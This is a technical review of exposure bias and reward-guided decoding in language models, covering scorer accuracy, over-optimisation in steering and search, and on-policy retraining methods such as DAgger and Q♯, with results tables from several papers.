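A bound that treats a whole run as lost after one disagreement is too pessimistic if the model can recover. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019, later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*), He, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on Wikipedia could recover. They gave it long prefixes of four kinds: real text, its own text, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. The model continued its own text about as well as real text. It still wrote fairly good text after shuffled words, and even after random words its output had some basic sentence structure.

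To measure the effect, they divided the quality of the model's continuations of real text by the quality of its continuations of its own text. A ratio above 1 means that its own text did harm. They scored quality with BLEU, which measures overlap with real text:

| Prefix length (words) | Ratio for the model's own text | Ratio for shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.998 | 1.059 |
| 40 | 1.003 | 1.082 |
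| 60 | 1.001 | 1.102 |

The model's own text did almost no harm, and the harm did not increase with length. Shuffled text did some harm, but less when the model wrote some of its own text before the measurement began. He et al. call this self-recovery.

These results are compatible with the faster growth of error that Arora and colleagues later measured in GPT-2, using texts much longer than the prefixes in the BLEU comparison. He and colleagues acknowledge that the BLEU comparison does not test whether a continuation fits its prefix, so it could miss a model that returns to fluent text but stays off the subject.

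Newer experiments on tasks with right and wrong answers have found less recovery. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models were more likely to make mistakes when their earlier mistakes remained in context. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns let it keep going for longer, but this works only on tasks that don't depend on earlier turns. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models in that experiment were no less prone to the effect, but it disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering.

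*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers varied how much of an answer's earlier text was correct and compared what followed with the unaltered answer at the same position. The change affected the accuracy of the later text, so harder questions coming later do not fully explain why accuracy declines over a long answer.

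Recovery also depends on the kind of error. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) found that small transformers trained only on clean sequences could still produce correct outputs from corrupted inputs. Recovery from a model's own errors seems harder. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to detect and correct them. This barely improved performance, because the artificial mistakes differed from the models' own. Even when a model detected its own mistake, it often repeated it. The recovery from shuffled words is therefore weak evidence that a steered model can recover from its own bad choice.

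Even full recovery would only return the model to ordinary text, which may not score highly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) distinguishes errors that rule out success from errors that do no lasting harm. If an output has to match a reference token for token, the first wrong token rules out success, but if it only has to keep the same meaning, a paraphrase doesn't put the next step at a disadvantage.

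Majumdar proves that if each step has at least probability ε of a terminal error, an output of L tokens succeeds with probability at most e^(−εL). With one terminal error per thousand tokens, the bound is 37 per cent at 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 per cent at 10,000. The proof assumes that adding tokens to two texts never brings them closer together. This rules out recovery from the start, so the exponential decline is not evidence against it. The proof does show that success over long outputs depends on the rate of terminal errors, which may be far lower than the rate of all errors.

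Majumdar also argues that errors spread less in code than in poetry, because a token of code depends mostly on its neighbours while a word in a poem may depend on any other word. With local dependencies, earlier errors multiply the limit on success by at least exp(−c₁L). With dependencies across the whole text, they multiply it by at most 2exp(−c₂L). These bounds are weak support for the claim, because both allow an exponential decline and the result doesn't show which is faster.

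### When the right model is not among the candidates

The guarantee for behaviour cloning assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when none of them is, a situation called misspecification. They compare the learned model with the best candidate available:

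D²(learned, target) ≤ C × D²(best candidate, target) + error from limited data

D² is again the squared Hellinger distance over whole outputs, and C is the approximation factor. If C were 1, the learner would get as close to the target as the best candidate, given unlimited data. They proved that for the ordinary logarithmic loss, C grows in proportion to H even with unlimited data.

Ignoring constant factors, a final score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most the distance from the target. If the best candidate has a squared distance of 0.0001, it loses at most 0.01. With C equal to 1,000, the learned model may have a squared distance of 0.1 and lose up to 0.32.

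Changing the loss does not remove this growth if the loss is still a sum of separate losses for each step. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues proved this even for a learner that is given the exact target up to the current step but has to set its behaviour at each step before it receives the target for the next. In their example, the choices at different steps have to fit together, and no such learner can ensure that they do. The learner's error is at least proportional to H times the best candidate's error.

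This result has two limitations. The candidates in the example have separate parameters for each step, unlike a transformer. The best candidate's squared distance from the target is only 2^(−H), or about 10^(−30) at 100 steps, so the error is negligible even when multiplied by 100. The paper acknowledges this and leaves a stronger example as an open problem. Its case against the ordinary logarithmic loss is better supported, because it gives an example in which the best candidate's error need not be so tiny and the learned model's error still grows with H.

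The growth is avoidable in principle. An existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, compares candidates in pairs by the probabilities they give to whole recorded outputs. It replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, so one output to which a candidate gives almost no probability cannot dominate the comparison. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues proved that the ρ-estimator keeps C constant as outputs get longer.

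The ρ-estimator must search over pairs of candidates, which is impractical for large models. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep C constant, even for a simple class of models with fixed features. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can use more computation to divide H by any fixed number, but C still grows with length.

### Which conditions a real scorer meets

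Two of the conditions for horizon-independent error are easy to meet. Most steering tasks have a single final score with a known maximum, and a developer can use one network to rate prefixes of every length.

The training conditions are harder to meet. To apply the guarantee of Foster and colleagues to steering, a developer would need examples from the target distribution and would have to train the scorer to maximize the probability that the steered model gives them. An attribute classifier may also be trained with a logarithmic loss, but that loss measures how well the classifier predicts the label of a finished text, not how well the steered model predicts the next token. The classifier's training texts also often come from the base model rather than the target distribution. Generating whole outputs and keeping the good ones would provide examples from the target, but steering is meant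 to replace that computationally intensive procedure.

Realizability is rarely plausible, because the scorer would have to be able to represent the true value function, at least up to factors that cancel in the rescaling. In the block experiment, this requires working out whether a number of digits is odd or even, and a value function for mathematical reasoning would have to recognize which half-finished solutions will succeed. Programs also often consider only the base model's most probable tokens. The steered model then gives zero probability to every output that contains a discarded token, so no scorer can make it match a target that gives such an output any probability. The logarithmic loss is infinite on that output, and the bound on C for this loss no longer applies.

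Consistency is the one condition that a developer can check without knowing any true values. The check requires only the base model's next-token probabilities and the scorer's ratings of a prefix and its continuations. Checking every continuation takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large, but sampling a few gives an estimate. The result also depends on which prefixes are checked. Steering favours continuations with high ratings, including those rated too high by mistake, so a scorer can look nearly consistent on the base model's text and be much less consistent on the text it helps to produce.

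## Does the scorer become less accurate on the text it steers towards?

Experiments on guided decoding give little direct evidence that a scorer becomes less accurate on steered text. They document many failures, but most of the experiments assess the quality of the finished text rather than the accuracy of the ratings that produced it, and covariate shift is only one possible cause of bad text. The scorer may have been just as inaccurate on ordinary text, or its errors may be small everywhere and add up. The program may also be selecting for errors, since keeping the highest-rated of many candidates tends to favour one that the scorer overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it can happen in a single step on familiar text.

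The early systems leave this question open. Yang and Klein judged FUDGE by its output, for example by the share of couplets that scanned and rhymed. GeDi (Krause et al., 2021) took ratings from language models conditioned on an attribute and turned them into probabilities with Bayes' rule. DExperts (also 2021) compared a model tuned on wanted text with one tuned on unwanted text. All three steered towards attributes such as topic or tone. Later developers wanted text that people prefer, so they used reward models, which introduced a new difficulty.

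### Rating fragments of an answer

In 2024, Khanov and colleagues introduced ARGS, which applies the usual steering rule to the base model's most probable tokens, using ratings from a reward model trained on whole answers. Rashid and colleagues had this method in mind when they proved that such a reward model can give a fragment any score. Their proof uses the fact that the training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two complete answers. Two reward models that agree on every complete answer therefore have the same loss, whatever scores they give fragments, so training does not favour the one that scores fragments sensibly.

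They call their remedy of training on fragments PARGS. Given unlimited data, the difference between two fragments' ratings gives the probability that an answer with the first opening beats an answer with the second in the preference data. These ratings still aren't the value function. Rashid and colleagues proved that each step of PARGS follows the ratio of two different optimised models, one for answers cut off at the current token and one for answers cut off a token earlier. In exact steering, both terms come from the same distribution over whole answers, so the intermediate values cancel, but in PARGS they need not cancel, even after perfect training. The researchers accepted this to keep the method practical, since an exact calculation would have to sum over every possible continuation.

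A year later, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) described a flaw in PARGS too, in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Suppose the best answer begins with A, and the preference data contain three comparisons. The best answer beats an answer that begins with B, and that B answer beats two other answers that begin with A. Answers that begin with A win only one of the three comparisons, so PARGS learns to prefer B. Its rating of an opening depends on how often the data contain bad continuations of that opening, as well as on how good the best continuation is.

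They raised a similar objection to Controlled Decoding, which rates a prefix by the average reward of the base model's completions. In their example, one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding rates the second opening higher, although only the first can lead to the best answer. They concluded that ratings should not depend on the base model. Their method, FaRMA, trains the rating of each prefix to equal the highest rating among its one-token continuations.

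That conclusion follows if the aim is to find the single best answer. But sampling from the target distribution requires ratings that depend on the base model, because the target does. The exact scorer at strength 1 averages the exponentials of the rewards, which gives about 202 for the risky opening and 55 for the safe one, so it would favour the risky opening by nearly four to one. The example goes wrong because it uses the average reward instead of the average exponential.

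The two papers tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue. A separate reward model, trained on whole answers, scored the results:

| Average reward | Summaries, GPT-2 Large (2024) | Dialogue, Llama 2 7B (2024) | Summaries, Llama 3.2 1B (2025) | Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
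| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| FaRMA | not tested | not tested | 2.05 | 1.80 |

The standard errors lie between 0.12 and 0.33, and the columns use different reward models, so scores can only be compared within a column. ARGS beat unsteered generation in all four. The proof shows that its training allows senseless ratings of fragments, but real networks evidently carry over some of what they learn from whole answers to fragments. PARGS was clearly better than ARGS only on the GPT-2 summaries, where GPT-4 preferred its output 73 per cent of the time. In the other three columns, the gap is no larger than about one standard error. The advantage on the GPT-2 summaries also depended on how many fragments the reward model was trained on. PARGS scored 1.64, barely above ARGS, with as many fragments as whole answers, and 2.32 with 1.5 times as many.

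Rashid and colleagues generated ten answers to each of 50 prompts. Answers to the same prompt overlapped slightly less under PARGS than under ordinary sampling from the most probable tokens, so PARGS did not gain its reward by making the output uniform.

Another remedy is to avoid scoring unfinished text. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) used a reward model trained on whole responses to steer a model that describes images. An unfinished word can lower the rating of a good caption, so they applied the reward model only at the end of each sentence and kept the best of 30 candidate sentences. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 15.05 to 4.53 per cent, but the share of real objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 81.3 to 76.0 per cent.

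A reward model trained on complete answers scores partial answers poorly because they are unlike its training data. This problem exists from the first token, before any steering has taken place. One could call it covariate shift in a broad sense, but training on steered answers would not fix it if those answers were also complete.

### A scorer that failed on one model and worked on another

Controlled Decoding does train on prefixes, so its failure on Llama 3 8B Instruct needs a different explanation. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, the scorer trained on rewards from the Skywork model did noticeable harm even at low strengths. With rewards from the UltraRM model, the best setting raised the average reward by only 0.06. Changing the learning rate and the scorer's architecture did not help.

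An exact scorer should not cause these losses. If each rating is the true average reward of the base model's completions, making highly rated tokens more likely raises the expected reward at every step, so the final average cannot fall below the base model's. This guarantee assumes that tokens are sampled, but these experiments always took the token with the highest combined score, so it applies only loosely. Even so, losses at low steering strengths suggest that the ratings are inaccurate.

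The same researchers got Controlled Decoding to work on Qwen3-8B with one of the architectures that failed on Llama, raising the average reward from 2.76 to 3.09 on one set of prompts and from 2.95 to 3.10 on another. ARGS worked on Llama, raising the reward from −0.24 to 1.87 and from 1.62 to 2.97 on the same two sets. Llama could therefore produce better-rated answers when a reward model guided it directly, so the failure was in the scorer that had to predict the reward in advance.

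Steering is an unlikely cause, because at low strength the steered text stays close to the base model's own, so a scorer that was accurate on base text should have produced some improvement. The paper suggests that Llama's answers to the training prompts may have differed too much from its answers to the test prompts. That would be covariate shift between prompts, which would affect unsteered answers just as much. This explanation is plausible, but a version of the scorer with reshaped rewards did well on Qwen despite a large shift in prompts. It was trained on Reddit-style questions and gave the best results of the methods compared on a set of malicious prompts. Comparing the Llama scorer's ratings with the actual rewards of unsteered answers, on training prompts and then on test prompts, would show whether the explanation is right.

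### Higher reward, worse answers

In the same paper, researchers steered Qwen3-8B with ARGS at strengths from 0.5 to 2 and had GPT-4 compare 300 of its answers with unsteered ones. As the strength increased, the average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unsteered ones dropped below 40 per cent. Capping each token's rating at 2 gave a lower reward but prevented the decline in quality.

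Here the guiding reward rose while an outside judge rated the answers worse. This is over-optimisation of a flawed reward, and a perfect value function would not help, because it would predict that same flawed reward exactly. On Llama, the guiding reward itself fell, so the ratings had failed to predict it.

A reward model's top scores may be unreliable even on ordinary text. Qwen3-8B wrote ten unsteered answers to each of 300 prompts, and two reward models, UltraRM and a Skywork model built on Qwen, ranked them. The two disagreed on 40 per cent of all pairs and ranked the same answer first for only 20 per cent of prompts, where random choice would give 10 per cent. Some of those disagreements must be near-ties, but a program that pushes hard towards the answer one model scores highest is partly optimising for that model's quirks.

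### Steering by length

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, steered a property that a program can measure exactly: the number of tokens in the output. Their scorer predicts how much text remains. They generated up to 16 answers to each training prompt and gave every token a label computed from the number of tokens still to come:

label = −(1 − γ^(tokens remaining))

For their Qwen2.5 models, γ was 0.997, so the label is −0.03 with 10 tokens left, −0.26 with 100 left and −0.95 with 1,000 left. Every token gets a label, without human judgement or a reward model.

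To produce an answer of exactly 500 tokens, the program converts the number of tokens still needed into a label at each step and chooses the candidate token whose predicted value is closest to it. After 400 tokens, for example, the label is −0.26. On a benchmark with target lengths from 32 to 1,024 tokens, this method reduced the average deviation of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 71 to 44 per cent of the target length and raised its score for length control from 30.9 to 64.8 out of 100.

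A deviation of 44 per cent means that many ratings were well off. Steering with hundreds of them in a row still controlled length better than not steering, probably because the program recalculates the remaining length at every step. If earlier errors have made the text too long, the next step aims for a shorter ending. A reward for helpfulness has no such running count. The result therefore shows that feedback can limit the effect of imperfect ratings, but it is much weaker evidence about scorers that work without feedback.

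Selecting from more candidates also helped here. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of candidate tokens from 1 to 128, and the score rose from 29 to 72, though not steadily. The program selects the token whose rating is closest to a target, not the one with the highest rating, so a larger pool does not systematically favour overrated tokens.

The researchers also tested a softer version that has no target length and makes tokens with shorter expected continuations more likely. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5 7B got 86.3 per cent of its answers right at an average of 192 tokens. When a prompt asked for short solutions and the program enforced the limit, it got 81.0 per cent right at 198 tokens. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, steering cut the average answer from 637 to 392 tokens, but accuracy fell from 55.8 to 50.7 per cent. The scorer rates only length,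 so steering can remove steps that the solution needs.

This study is one of the few to measure a scorer's accuracy at different points in the output. On ordinary completions of mathematics problems, the scorer was more accurate once part of the completion was written. Its average relative error was 26.9 per cent for predictions from the prompt alone and 15.1 per cent for predictions made partway through. But the error at each position also depended on γ, with larger values giving smaller errors early in the text and larger errors near the end. A scorer's error can therefore rise towards the end of a text because of how the researchers defined the labels, even without drift.

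All of these measurements used unsteered text. Zhang and colleagues note that their scorer predicts lengths for the model that generated the scorer's training data, and that they tested only modest departures from that model. Their results show no sign of covariate shift, but the departures were too small to rule it out under strong steering.

### Search with a growing budget

Over-optimisation should get worse when a program has more candidates to choose from, and search on mathematics problems can test this. In beam search, the program generates several candidates for the next step of a solution, keeps those the scorer rates highest and continues from them. The usual comparison is repeated sampling, in which the base model writes complete solutions without guidance.

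Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the two with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. One of their scorers predicts whether a partial solution will reach the right answer. The table gives the advantage of search with this scorer over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on the five difficulty levels of MATH:

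| Finished solutions per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

Search was well ahead when each method produced one solution but behind at every level when each produced 32, even though it generated eight candidates per step for every solution it kept. The same reversal happened on GSM8K and with a scorer that judges whether each step is correct. Part of the deficit comes from the measure, because coverage rewards variety and the 32 survivors of a beam search can share most of their steps. Coverage also counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, even if nobody could tell which one, so it suits computer-checked proofs better than everyday questions.

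To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues had the base model continue from the candidate steps to a final answer, and counted a candidate as valid if any of its completions was correct. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches, depending on the model and problem set, the program had valid candidates at some step and discarded all of them.

They then looked at the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had a valid one among them, but the scorer's success at keeping a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or declined. The base model writes every first-step candidate before any rating has influenced the text, so covariate shift from steering cannot have caused this part of the failure.

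Over-optimisation easily explains this. Suppose one wrong first step in a hundred gets a higher rating than any valid step, and the program keeps only the top candidate. The chance that at least one wrong candidate is overrated in this way is 8 per cent with 8 wrong candidates and 92 per cent with 256. The scorer is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger search is much more likely to include an overrated wrong step, which the program then keeps.

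In one of two attempted remedies, the program drew the surviving candidates at random, giving higher-rated ones a better chance. At every setting Yu and colleagues tried, this kept a valid candidate more often than strict ranking did. At the setting where ratings had the least influence, a candidate rated 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to survive as one rated 0, so the choice was close to pure chance. It still beat strict ranking by 6 percentage points on MATH and by 11 on problems from a difficulty level missing from the training data. The program kept eight candidates and needed only one to be valid, which favors a varied selection, but a good ranking ought to overcome that advantage.

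In the other remedy, the base model completed each partial solution once, and the program used the scorer's rating of the completed solution instead of its rating of the partial one. This improved selection on all four problem sets, by 1.7 to 6.0 points, so the rating of one random completion was a better guide to a partial solution than the scorer's direct rating of it. The scorer was least accurate early in a solution, where its errors do the most damage because the program cannot return to a path it has discarded.

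The deficit at 32 solutions also grew when a difficulty level was left out of training, from 19.3 to 25.8 points on level 4 and from 23.9 to 32.8 on level 5. This could be covariate shift between problems, but the base model's training left out the same level, so the comparison does not isolate the scorer's effect.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, measured the accuracy of a single final answer instead of coverage. They steered Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B with two scorers built from the same 7-billion-parameter network. One rates whether each step is correct, and the other predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer. They treated MATH as familiar ground for the scorers and the other four datasets as unfamiliar:

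| Accuracy (per cent) | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights & Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unsteered answer | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Beam search by step correctness | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam search by expected outcome | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |

On the three datasets outside mathematics, search by step correctness did worse than a single unsteered answer. The scorer that predicts outcomes also learned from mathematics but helped on every dataset, so unfamiliar subjects cannot be the whole explanation. The results differ because the scorers rate different things, and a step that restates the question is correct but brings the solution no closer. Search by step correctness also generated more text, at 19,837 tokens per problem against 12,337, which would fit with solutions that repeat themselves. The score was biased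 towards correct but unhelpful steps from the start, and search amplified that bias.

Fadeeva and colleagues then increased the budget, raising both the number of surviving paths and the number of candidates per path from one to eight. On MATH, beam search remained competitive with the other methods. With step correctness as the score, it began to get worse at about three paths on ScienceQA and about five on OlympiadBench. They attribute the decline to the search picking the highest ratings from scorers that are less reliable outside their training domain. Each curve is based on only 100 problems, so the standard error of an accuracy can reach 5 percentage points, and it is uncertain where the decline begins.

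A further test supports their explanation. They added random noise to the ratings, and accuracy generally fell as the noise increased. On ScienceQA, it fell more for beam search than for a sampling method. This noise is the same size on familiar and unfamiliar prefixes, so it can reduce accuracy without covariate shift, and can reduce it more when the program always takes the top-rated candidate.

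Their own method uses the same two scorers less aggressively. It draws one candidate step at a time from the base model and accepts it with a probability that depends on the product of the two ratings. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected candidates by a weighted draw. It writes five solutions and takes the most common answer. Averaged over the five datasets, its best setting got 63.1 per cent right. Beam search with the same product of ratings got 60.8 per cent with the same kind of vote and 53.6 per cent without it. Keeping only a narrow set of highly rated paths therefore caused much of the loss in accuracy that had seemed to come from bad ratings.

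### A test that would separate the causes

None of these studies compares a scorer's accuracy on steered and unsteered prefixes at the same position, which is needed to answer the question. Researchers could do this without much difficulty. They would use the same prompts to generate one set of texts with the base model and another with the steered model, then cut both sets at fixed points, such as after 50, 200 and 800 tokens. The base model would complete each prefix many times, and the average final score of the completions would estimate the prefix's true value. Researchers could then compare this estimate with the scorer's rating. They could do the same for several possible next tokens, since steering depends only on how the candidates compare.

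Selection complicates the comparison, because a steered prefix was chosen partly for its high score. That score will tend to be too high even if the text is just like the scorer's training text. A second scorer, trained the same way on separate completions and not used for steering, can help separate this effect from a loss of accuracy on steered text. If only the steering scorer overrates the prefixes, the program has selected for that scorer's chance errors. If both scorers overrate them, and both are accurate on base text, the errors come from the kind of text that steering produces.

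| Cause | Scorer's error on base prefixes | Scorer's error on steered prefixes | Second scorer's error on steered prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor from the start | large | large | large |
| Covariate shift | small | large, and larger at high strength | large |
| Selection of chance errors | small | ratings too high | small |
| Bias accumulation | small | small | small |
| Flawed final score | small | small | small |

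The last two rows look alike because neither fault shows up in the accuracy of single ratings. To detect bias accumulation, researchers could vary output length on a task of constant difficulty, such as the letter strings of Rohatgi and colleagues, and check whether the distance from the target grows with length. To detect a flawed final score, they need an outside judge, as in the ARGS experiment on Qwen. If several causes are present at once, the sizes of the errors would show which matters most.

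This test would take a moderate amount of computation. If the final score is 0 or 1, about 100 completions are enough to estimate a prefix's value to within about 0.05. Testing 200 prompts, with two sets of texts and three positions, would therefore take 120,000 completions. Yu and colleagues already ran a comparable analysis, with 16 completions for each of 64 candidates at every step of a search on MATH. Their first steps contain no steering and their later steps do, so data of this kind may partly answer the question. A fair comparison would have to match steps by the share of valid candidates, because they found that the scorer failed most often where valid candidates were rare.

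## Does retraining the scorer on steered text stop the drift?

The natural remedy for covariate shift is to train the scorer on steered text. Imitation learning has a well-tested version of this remedy, called on-policy correction, in which a learner trains on the situations its own behaviour leads to. The standard method is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011.

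### How DAgger works

DAgger starts with a model trained by behaviour cloning. The model performs the task, and an expert names the right action in every situation it reaches, but the model's own action decides what happens next. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new model on all of it and repeats the process. After the last round, it keeps the model that performs best in validation. The expert may also take some of the actions in the first rounds, because early models can be so poor that they spend much of a run in situations no competent model would reach.

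Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart can fall off. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images. As in Bagnell's driving example, training a cloned model on more of the expert's laps did not help. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned model often got stuck against obstacles, and more recordings of the expert did not teach it to get free. DAgger's later rounds included those situations, and the model learned to escape. In both games, DAgger did better than cloning with the same number of labelled examples, so the improvement came from which situations the data covered.

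A test on handwriting is closer to text generation, because the model reads a word one letter at a time and uses its guess for the previous letter to help with the next. It got 82 per cent of letters right without the previous guess, 83.6 per cent when it trained with correct previous letters, and 85.5 per cent with DAgger. The gain is small, but the previous guess is also only a small part of the model's input.

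### What one mistake costs

DAgger's guarantee depends on recoverability. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert makes every later choice. If the learner disagrees with the expert on a share ε of steps, then:

cost(learner) ≤ cost(expert) + uHε

The bound comes from comparing runs in which the learner controls the first t of H steps and the expert controls the rest. Raising t from 0 to H turns the expert's run into the learner's, one step at a time. Each increase changes who acts at a single step. Before and after the change, the learner has written the history up to that step and the expert finishes the run. The cost can therefore rise only if the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's, which has probability ε_t, and then by at most u. Adding up the H changes gives an extra cost of at most u × (sum of ε_t) =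 uHε (uTε in the original notation, where T is the number of steps).

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the learner makes one mistake per run on average. If u = 2, its mistakes add at most 2 to the cost. For the same numbers, behaviour cloning's bound, H²ε, is 100, which is the cost of failing at every step. But behaviour cloning's ε is measured in situations the expert reaches, while the ε in uHε is measured in those the learner reaches, where a low error rate is harder to achieve.

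*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates the role of recovery with a task in which one state has no penalty and every other state adds a penalty of 1 per step. The expert never leaves the penalty-free state, so its recordings contain no example of how to return. A cloned model can therefore incur an extra penalty proportional to H²ε, even if a single correct action would bring it back. With DAgger, the expert demonstrates how to return, and the extra penalty is proportional to kHε if returning takes k steps. If there is no way back, the expert's labels can't help the model recover, and every method can incur the quadratic penalty.

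### Why some round must succeed

The bound requires a model that is accurate in the situations it reaches itself, but each retrained model may reach new ones. Retraining could in principle continue forever without producing a model that meets this requirement. Ross and colleagues ruled this out with a result from online learning, which studies learners that must make each choice before seeing the data used to evaluate it.

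In each round, DAgger chooses a model and then runs it to produce the situations on which it is judged. The loss for that round is the model's disagreement with the expert in those situations, which is the ε in the bound. Regret is the average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Training on all the data so far picks the model that would have done best over all earlier rounds combined. For certain well-behaved losses, this strategy drives regret towards zero. The average loss then approaches that of the best single model, and the model from at least one round must do at least as well as the average.

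The error can still be high under this argument, because even the best single model may be too small to imitate the expert in every situation that earlier models reached. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, a condition that neural network training does not meet. The number of rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to uH, which means hundreds of rounds for 100 steps and u = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms. The two game experiments got good results from 20 rounds, and the methods for retraining scorers usually stop after two.

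### The worst case for interaction

Without recoverability, asking the expert for help does not remove quadratic growth. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that even if a learner can perform the task N times and query the expert at every step, there is a task on which it falls short of the expert by at least about |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations. Some situations are so rare that N runs may miss them. When the learner later meets one, it knows neither what the expert would do nor what each action would lead to, and a wrong guess can lose all the remaining reward. The bound contains H² because the learner has about a |S|/N chance of meeting such a situation at each of the H steps, and the reward it can lose also grows with H.

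Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so DAgger cannot beat it in the worst case. According to *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), a variant of DAgger needs no more samples than behaviour cloning even without recoverability. When mistakes are recoverable, the bounds collected in *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) imply that DAgger needs about H/u times fewer samples, or 50 times fewer for 100 steps and u = 2. Liu, Xu and colleagues also warn that recoverability often fails in risky tasks, where one bad action does great damage.

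These results apply only partly to text. There are so many possible prefixes that |S|H²/N exceeds any possible loss. In text generation, the result of appending a token is always known. Rajaraman and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to reduce the growth from H² to H^1.5, but only for deterministic experts, and a perfectly steered model samples its tokens at random.

Most steering tasks have a single final score between 0 and 1. One wrong token lowers that score by at most 1, so u is at most 1 and the loss is at most Hε. Behaviour cloning has the same linear bound for a final score, and Foster and colleagues removed even that growth for log-loss behaviour cloning under the conditions described earlier. On-policy training therefore does not improve the worst-case growth rate here, but it can still reduce ε on the prefixes that steering produces. Its bound is also tighter when u is small.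 If one bad token lowers the expected score by at most 0.02, then 1,000 tokens with an error rate of 1 per cent lower it by at most 0.2. The bound Hε would be 10, which is uninformative because the score cannot fall by more than 1.

### Steered openings and base-model endings

Applying DAgger to a scorer requires an expert to provide labels. The perfectly steered model would be the ideal expert, but it isn't available. However, the scorer needs labels that are values instead of actions, and the base model can supply those by completing prefixes, including ones that the steered model wrote.

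Zhou and colleagues built their method, Q♯, on this fact. For each training answer, the program draws a random step. The steered model writes the text before that step, the base model writes the rest, and the final reward becomes the label. For example, if the program draws step 80 of a 200-token answer, the steered model writes the first 79 tokens and the base model finishes. If the answer is wrong, every prefix from the switch onwards gets the label 0. Shorter prefixes get no label, because the steered model helped to complete them and the result would not measure the base model's success. The program adds the new examples to the old ones, retrains the scorer on all of them and uses it to steer the next round.

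In Q♯, the base model always writes the ending, so the correct rating of a prefix never changes between rounds. Labels from the first round therefore remain valid in the second, and training stays an ordinary prediction problem. Q♯ resembles AggreVaTe, a 2014 relative of DAgger in which the expert finishes a run that the learner began.

The training data still doesn't fully cover steered text. A labelled prefix of 150 tokens may contain 20 steered tokens followed by 130 from the base model, but in use the scorer has helped to choose all 150. Long prefixes written entirely under steering enter the data only when the program draws a late step for switching to the base model.

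Zhou and colleagues proved that the average shortfall from the best possible steered model goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, provided the scorer can represent the true distribution of rewards. The proof uses the same no-regret argument as DAgger. It also requires a random token at each switch, so that the scorer learns about continuations the steered model would avoid, but the practical version of Q♯ omits this token. The bound is loose for text because it includes vocabulary size as a factor. At the guidance strength used in their experiments, one of its terms also contains a factor that reaches exp(10), or about 22,000, for prefixes that can no longer succeed.

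Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) give a different reason to train value functions on the learner's own behaviour. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, they studied learners that choose actions using a learned value function. Such a learner may be too small to reproduce everything the expert does but large enough to represent how good each action is. They proved that this capacity is enough if the learner can query the expert along its own runs, but not if it has only recordings of the expert, in which case the amount of data must grow with the number of situations or the complexity of the expert's behaviour. This is because a value-based learner can earn the expert's reward by a different route, which takes it into situations that the recordings lack.

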